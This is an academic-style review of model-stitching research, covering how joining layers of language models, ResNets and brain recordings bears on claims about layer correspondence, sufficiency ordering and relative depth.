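Studies that join different language models have mostly connected them at the same relative depth. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connected five models through a shared space, always halfway through each model, even if the layer numbers differed. One model's upper layers could make predictions from another's converted activation. However, all five models had passed a test of whether a linear map could match their activations to those of a reference model. Candidates scored either at least 90% or at most 5% on this test, so the results don't extend to arbitrary pairs.

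Kotama and colleagues joined two 32-layer language models, Pythia and the recurrent RWKV, after the same layer number in each. When they compared every pair of layers without the adapter, the layer with the same number was the most similar by CKA in only two of 32 cases and the easiest to predict with a linear map in only three. They fitted and scored these maps on the same data, which inflates the scores. Equal depth had no clear advantage in these comparisons, but the researchers did not test joins at unequal depths.

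Their adapter could make such a test unusually easy to interpret because it uses the same weights for all 32 layers, adjusting only the average and scale of the activations for each one, and was trained only on pairs at equal depth. A researcher could use it to convert RWKV's activation after layer 24 into Pythia's coordinates and feed the result into Pythia after layer 8, without training on that pair. If this worked, the adapter could not have learned to exploit that combination of layers, and shared coordinates within one network would not be enough to explain the result.

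## What stitching results can show about layer correspondence

The success of deep-to-shallow stitching seems to show that layers have no single counterpart. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. If a stitch from sender layer $i$ into receiver layer $j$ succeeds, layer $i$ can do layer $j$'s job.
2. Layers that can do the same job are similar.
3. A deep layer stitches successfully into every receiver layer at or before its own relative depth.
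4. So a deep layer is similar to all of those layers and has no single counterpart among them.

This argument can wrongly imply that two layers are similar. When Balogh and Jelasity stitched a ResNet-18 to itself, the last block stitched perfectly into the first, which by this argument would make the two blocks similar. But stitching them in the reverse direction lost most of the accuracy, and there is independent evidence that early layers compute generic features while the last layers group images by class. The stitching scores are real, at least for small image classifiers, so the mistake must be in how the argument infers similarity from them.

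### What counts as doing the job

Hernandez and colleagues call two representations functionally similar if the networks use them for the same or similar purposes. A stitching experiment tests the weaker condition that the receiver's remaining layers can reach the right answers from the stitch's output.

Smith and colleagues trained a sender on patches of plain colour, one colour per class, and stitched it into a network trained on greyscale digits. They trained and tested the stitch only on colour patches. The digit network alone classified 99.0% of digits correctly, and the stitched network classified 100% of the colours correctly at every cut.

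The receiver's layers normally pass on information about shapes, which later layers use to tell a 3 from an 8. The colour sender can't supply this information, because its inputs contain no shapes. It supplies ten distinguishable signals, and the stitch maps each one to a different class. If layer $j$'s job is only to lead to the right class on the test inputs, a successful stitch shows that layer $i$ can do it, but that is a very small job. If the job includes passing on the information about the image that layer $j$ normally does, step 1 is false.

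The stitch itself may also contribute to the stitched network's accuracy. When Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch on digits with matching background colours, accuracy rose above that of the unstitched network. A stitch that only copied its input would have left accuracy unchanged.

### A relation with a direction

Similarity works both ways. If layer $i$ is similar to layer $j$, then $j$ is equally similar to $i$. Stitching doesn't work like this, so step 2 fails even if we accept step 1. A better description of a successful stitch is that layer $i$ suffices for layer $j$. With $s_{i\to j}$ for the relative accuracy of the join and $\tau$ for a threshold such as 0.95, we can define

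$$i \succeq j \quad\text{if}\quad s_{i\to j}\ge\tau$$

High accuracy after stitching does not show that the two stitched layers have similar representations. If the only test is task accuracy, a late layer's output can replace an early layer's because more of the computation is already complete. The reverse substitution can fail because too few layers remain to finish the computation.

Stitching results can depend on direction even when the layers are at equal depth. Smith and colleagues stitched together two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other on versions with altered textures, which forced it to rely on shape. Stitching the photograph network into the shape network just before the final classifier gave 74.3% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for the shape network alone. The reverse gave 49.2%, compared with 76.1% for the photograph network alone. If these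 scores measured similarity, the same two layers would be fully similar in one direction and clearly dissimilar in the other.

Part of the difference comes from the test images, since each stitch was trained and scored on the sender's kind of image. The shape network itself classifies only 56.2% of the altered images correctly. Reversing a stitch can therefore also change how hard the task is, which is another reason not to treat the score as a property of the two layers alone.

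Sufficiency can put layers in order without pairing them. If the triangle of high scores were exact, layer $i$ would suffice for layer $j$ ($i \succeq j$) whenever its relative depth was at least as great ($i/I \ge j/J$). Two layers would then suffice for each other only at equal relative depth, so requiring success in both directions would recover a pairing. A simple penalty for skipped layers would produce the same pairs.

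A proper ordering must also be transitive, meaning that if $i \succeq j$ and $j \succeq k$, then $i \succeq k$. Exact direct matching guarantees this, because applying one affine map after another gives a third affine map. Task-loss training doesn't guarantee it, because a stitch from $i$ into $j$ may get the right answers with activations quite unlike layer $j$'s own, and a second stitch, trained on layer $j$'s normal activations, may fail on them. Researchers can check a grid for violations, which a perfect triangle doesn't contain, by looking for three layers where the stitches from $i$ into $j$ and from $j$ into $k$ succeed but the stitch from $i$ into $k$ fails.

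### Reading the edge of the triangle

If success only means that one layer suffices for another, most cells below the diagonal add little. The informative number in each row is the deepest receiver layer that the sender layer can replace:

$$e(i) = \max\{\,j : s_{i\to j}\ge\tau\,\}$$

If we read $e(i)$ as the limit of layer $i$'s successful stitches, it places the layer on the receiver's depth scale, even though no single cell stands out as the layer's match. Successful stitches short of that limit don't change $e(i)$. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the proportional edge may reveal properties of ResNets that don't depend on their length.

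The edge's exact position depends on the threshold. In Balogh and Jelasity's ResNet-18, the join from layer 2 into layer 4 kept 94% of the accuracy, and the join from layer 5 into layer 8 kept 88%. Neither join counts as a success with $\tau = 0.95$, but both do with $\tau = 0.85$, which moves layer 5's edge to the end of the network. Researchers who use the edge as a measure of depth should therefore report it for several thresholds.

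The edge may instead reflect only how much processing is left after the join. Feeding a middle layer's output into a late layer would then fail because too little computation follows, whatever features the two layers represent. Consistent with this, the edge coincides with the line where a stitched network runs one full network's worth of layers.

The better version of the rival reading is that the edge depends on how far the sender has separated the classes and how much the receiver's remaining layers can add. The crudest version, in which the number of layers itself matters, can't be right. Suppose we insert a residual block into the sender that adds nothing to its input, so $F(x)=0$. The sender now has one more layer, but the activation after that block is the same as before it, so the best stitch and its score must be the same too.

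Researchers could test the two interpretations by training two senders of the same design on the same labels, making one rely on shape and the other on texture. They could train small classifiers of several sizes on each sender layer's activations to estimate how much work remains to predict the label. They would then compare layers from the two senders that have equal estimates, using test images in which both shape and texture predict the label.

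- If only the remaining work matters, those layers should have the same edge in any receiver.
- If the edge marks matching features, the sender that shares the receiver's cue should reach deeper receiver layers.

The colour experiments slightly support the remaining-work reading, since senders that relied on colour could be stitched into a digit network at all five cuts. But colours are so easy to tell apart that almost no work is left even after an early layer. Smith and colleagues also joined layers only at equal depth. Shape and texture would make a harder and more useful comparison.

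### The dispute about success and failure

Hernandez and colleagues still favour functional comparison despite their own puzzling results. They argue that researchers understand tasks much better than the geometry of activations. For example, a loss of ten percentage points in accuracy is easier to interpret than a distance of 0.045 between two activations.

Balogh and Jelasity hold that task-loss stitching can be evidence only for a lack of functional similarity. So many solutions satisfy the objective that success shows little about similarity, but this should also make failure informative.

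Smith and colleagues reject the inference that two layers correspond if stitching succeeds, because success can come from unrelated information. They also reject the inference that the layers don't correspond if stitching fails, because training may simply not have found a good stitch. Nor do they accept that a stitched network that beats its receiver shows the sender's representation to be better. Stitching a colour-trained sender into a digit network gave higher accuracy than the digit network alone on digits with matching colours. When they swapped the two networks, the stitched network again beat its receiver at some layers, and the two representations can't each be better than the other.

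Athanasiadis and colleagues accept success as evidence of similarity only if the two networks also ignore the same differences between inputs. They stitched four senders into one CIFAR-10 classifier:

- the classifier itself
- a copy trained from different starting values
- a network that learned its features without labels
- a network trained on images where a coloured pixel revealed the class

Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four senders. With the invariance-aware training of Athanasiadis and colleagues, agreement fell more sharply for each successive sender, and for the last it quickly dropped to chance. Most people would expect this order, which makes it weaker evidence. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check a measure against.

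The disagreement about failure is easier to settle if we separate whether a good stitch exists from what its existence would mean. Only a success settles the first question, because a failed stitch might work with better training. Between DINOv2 and SigLIP2 at layer 2, for example, better pre-training doubled the accuracy of the same type of stitch. Smith and colleagues are therefore right that one failed run shows little.

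But failures can still be evidence. Let $q$ be the probability that training misses a good stitch when one exists. If no good stitch exists, training always fails, so a failure multiplies the odds that none exists by

$$\frac{1}{q}$$

With $q = 0.5$ the odds only double, but with $q = 0.05$ they rise twentyfold. Researchers could estimate $q$ by scrambling the receiver's own activations with a known, reversible affine map and training a stitch to undo it. A good stitch then exists by construction, so the share of runs that fail to find one is an estimate of $q$. The real problem may be harder than this test, so the estimate could be too low.

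Repeated runs help if their failures are independent. Five runs that each miss a good stitch half the time would all miss it about 3% of the time. Repeating runs helps much less if every run has the same problem, such as a weak error signal.

By this standard, the low shallow-to-deep scores in Balogh and Jelasity's grid deserve more weight than those of Hernandez and colleagues, because Balogh and Jelasity gave each stitch a better starting point and trained it for longer.

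A successful stitch is evidence that two layers are similar only if stitches succeed more often between similar layers than between dissimilar ones. In Balogh and Jelasity's ResNet-18, every stitch from a later layer into an earlier one kept nearly all of the accuracy, so a success there barely changes the odds that the two layers are similar. A success from an earlier layer into a later one would be more informative, because most of those stitches fail.

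### Brain activity as the sender

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare artificial networks with the brain. In humans and monkeys, object recognition depends on a series of brain areas called the ventral visual stream, which runs from V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Researchers usually compare these areas with network layers by measuring how well activity in one predicts activity in the other, which is called shared variance.

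These comparisons tend to pair early areas with early layers and late areas with late layers. Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, assigned each of 25,915 voxels, the small volumes of brain that a scanner measures, to one of a network's eight layers. The voxels grouped by layer overlapped systematically with the visual areas, in the same early-to-late order.

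Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, objected that much of the shared activity may be irrelevant to recognising objects. They instead fitted a linear map from brain recordings to a layer of VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, and ran the remaining layers on the map's output to see whether the network gave the right answer. They fitted the map to reproduce the layer's normal activation and tested it on images left out of the fitting. This is direct matching with a brain area as the sender, scored by the network's final output.

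They used three existing datasets:

| Dataset | Recordings | Images | Earliest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD5000 | Brain scans of three people | 1,916 images in 958 classes | Early visual areas, combined |
| Generic Object Decoding | Human brain scans | 1,200 images in 150 classes | V1 |
| Macaque recordings | Electrodes in two monkeys | 3,200 images of 64 objects | V4 |

For the human data, the measure was how well the network ranked the correct class above the others. The images in the monkey data didn't fit the network's classes, so the network's output was compared instead with its output for the image itself.

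In all three datasets, stitching worked best at late layers for every brain area, including V1. When Sexton and Love reanalysed the same monkey recordings using shared variance instead, they found the usual pairing of early areas with early layers and late areas with late layers.

#### The recurrent explanation

Sexton and Love attribute the result to recurrent connections, which carry signals from later areas back to earlier ones. On their account, IT sends information about the object's class back to early areas, so recordings from an early area contain some of this information, even though most of the activity there still reflects simple features.

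They tested this on the monkey recordings in steps of 10 milliseconds, using Granger causality. One series of measurements Granger-causes a second if its past values improve predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. V4 predicted IT first when the measure was plain spike counts, but IT predicted V4 first when the measure was how well each area could drive the network. Later, each area predicted the other in both measures.

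This is good but not conclusive evidence that information useful for recognition reaches V4 from later in the stream, because a third area sending signals to both with different delays could produce the same order. The monkey data also include no V1 recordings, so they don't test the explanation for the most surprising match.

#### The controls and a simpler explanation

Poor recordings could also favour late layers, and Sexton and Love ran several controls for this:

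- They replaced the brain data with the images' own pixels, reduced to 1,200 numbers per image. The map then worked best at one of the earliest layers, so the method has no built-in bias against early layers.
- They added random noise to the network's activations. Its effect on the last convolutional layer was smaller when more layers came in between, so errors at an early layer don't necessarily grow.
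- They trained the map on the correct labels instead of on imitation, and in another version they simplified the target activations. Both gave the same pattern, with lower accuracy.

The pixel control is the most useful, but unlike brain recordings, pixels have no noise. The noise control is weaker because later layers may average out random noise, whereas a linear map from poor recordings loses the same kinds of detail every time. In the large vision models that Mai and colleagues stitched, errors left by direct matching grew, especially after early joins.

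Sexton and Love also reply that recordings too poor to drive an early layer can't establish a correspondence with that layer. They are right, but it doesn't follow that V1 corresponds to a late layer.

A simpler explanation is that late layers need little more than information about the object's class. V1 recordings might contain that information because of feedback, or because simple features vary with the type of object. For instance, photographs of aeroplanes often have large areas of blue. An early layer would need a detailed pattern of edges and colours across the image, which a brain scan can't supply. A weak signal from almost any source would therefore work best at a late layer.

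The strictest version of this explanation, in which only class labels get through, is inconsistent with the map's ability to handle categories, such as horses, that were missing from the data used to fit it. So late layers must receive a graded description that can also represent new categories. Standard classifiers trained directly on the brain scans performed at chance, probably because they had so few examples of each class. VGG-16, by contrast, had already learned how categories relate to one another from about a million photographs.

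Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding noise to the pixel control until it predicts early-layer activations no better than V1 recordings do. If the noisy pixels worked best at late layers, poor detail would be enough to explain the V1 result, since pixels contain no feedback from IT. If they still worked best at early layers, the recurrent explanation would become much more likely.

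#### Related findings and replies

An earlier study that mapped activity in the same direction, *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021), found a different pattern. It predicted the activations of individual units in 29 networks from human brain scans and recorded which brain area predicted each unit best. In AlexNet and the VGG networks, the best-predicting area moved gradually from early to late brain areas as the layers got deeper. This order was much weaker in ResNets. On a combined score with an estimated upper limit of 0.59, AlexNet scored 0.42 and a 152-layer ResNet scored 0.14.

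The two studies differ in both what they predicted and how they chose matches. Sexton and Love chose the best layer for each area, while Nonaka and colleagues chose the best area for each unit. The invented scores below show how these choices can lead to different conclusions.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| **V1** | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| **IT** | 0.52 | 0.75 |

V1 and IT both match the late layer best when we compare layers within each area (along the rows). But when we compare areas within each layer (down the columns), V1 is the best match for the early layer and IT for the late one. So all areas can match late layers best even when areas and layers still correspond in early-to-late order.

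The most detailed reply to Sexton and Love is *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, by the philosophers Grujičić and Illari. They think replacing a layer's activity with brain activity improves on measuring shared variance, because it connects a brain area to behaviour. But they point out a conflict with a 2019 experiment by Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, who used a network layer matched to V4 to design images that controlled V4 neurons. Some of those images drove neurons beyond their usual maximum. That success supports the conventional match for V4, while Sexton and Love matched V4 to late layers. Grujičić and Illari conclude that neither study has yet explained how the brain recognises objects.

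The two results conflict less if each describes a relation in only one direction. Bashivan and colleagues used a middle layer of the network to predict V4 neurons, while Sexton and Love used V4 recordings to drive a late layer. These findings can both hold because neither implies that V4 has only one counterpart in the network.

Pham, Matsui and Chikazoe (2023) briefly mention the result in their review, *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, and suggest that feedback may regulate how areas and layers correspond. This suggestion agrees with Sexton and Love's explanation, but the review adds no new test of it.

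*Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) weakens the case for the conventional pairing, although it doesn't test that explanation. The researchers trained networks directly on brain scans from eight people. One network had a single chain of layers for areas V1 to V4, and another had a separate branch for each area. The two predicted brain activity about equally well, but later areas required more steps of processing only in the single chain. A network can therefore predict activity in these areas accurately without arranging them in order of depth.

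### Consequences for the four correspondence claims

Stitching modestly supports the best-match claim, that every layer closely resembles some layer of the other network. Layers at the same position in similar networks usually stitch well, while untrained networks stitch poorly across much of the grid of layer pairs. The degree of resemblance depends on the test. Under invariance-aware training, two networks that differed only in their starting values agreed less with each other than a network did when stitched to itself.

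Stitching provides little evidence for or against the uniqueness claim. Relative accuracy rarely rises far above 1, so all the layers in a row could score high even if one matches much better than the rest. Successful deep-to-shallow stitching therefore doesn't refute uniqueness, but it means that success at equal depth is no longer evidence for it. Measures without this ceiling, such as the distance that remains after direct matching, are more informative, at least for ResNets.

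Stitching results best support the claim that layers correspond in order. As the sender layer gets deeper, the edge of the triangle moves to later receiver layers. The edge would move this way whether it marks matching features or only the amount of computation left, because both change steadily with depth. The order alone is therefore weak evidence that the layers represent the same features.

The relative-depth claim depends mainly on joins between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The first three stages end 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through ResNet-18, and 19%, 44% and 81% of the way through ResNet-34. A simpler rule that matches layers by stage would therefore give nearly the same edge as matching them by relative depth, which makes the two rules hard to distinguish.

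Two of the five-block networks that Hernandez and colleagues trained allow a better test. Network A has two blocks in its first stage and one in each of the others, while network B has its extra block in the last stage. Block 3 therefore ends the second stage in A and the third stage in B. Suppose B's block 3 feeds into A after A's block 4, which also ends a third stage. If layers correspond by relative depth, this join should do worse than those below the edge, because 3/5 is less than 4/5, but if they correspond by stage, it should do just as well. Hernandez and colleagues stitched every pair of these networks, so their grids already include this result, although the expected difference may be small with so few blocks.
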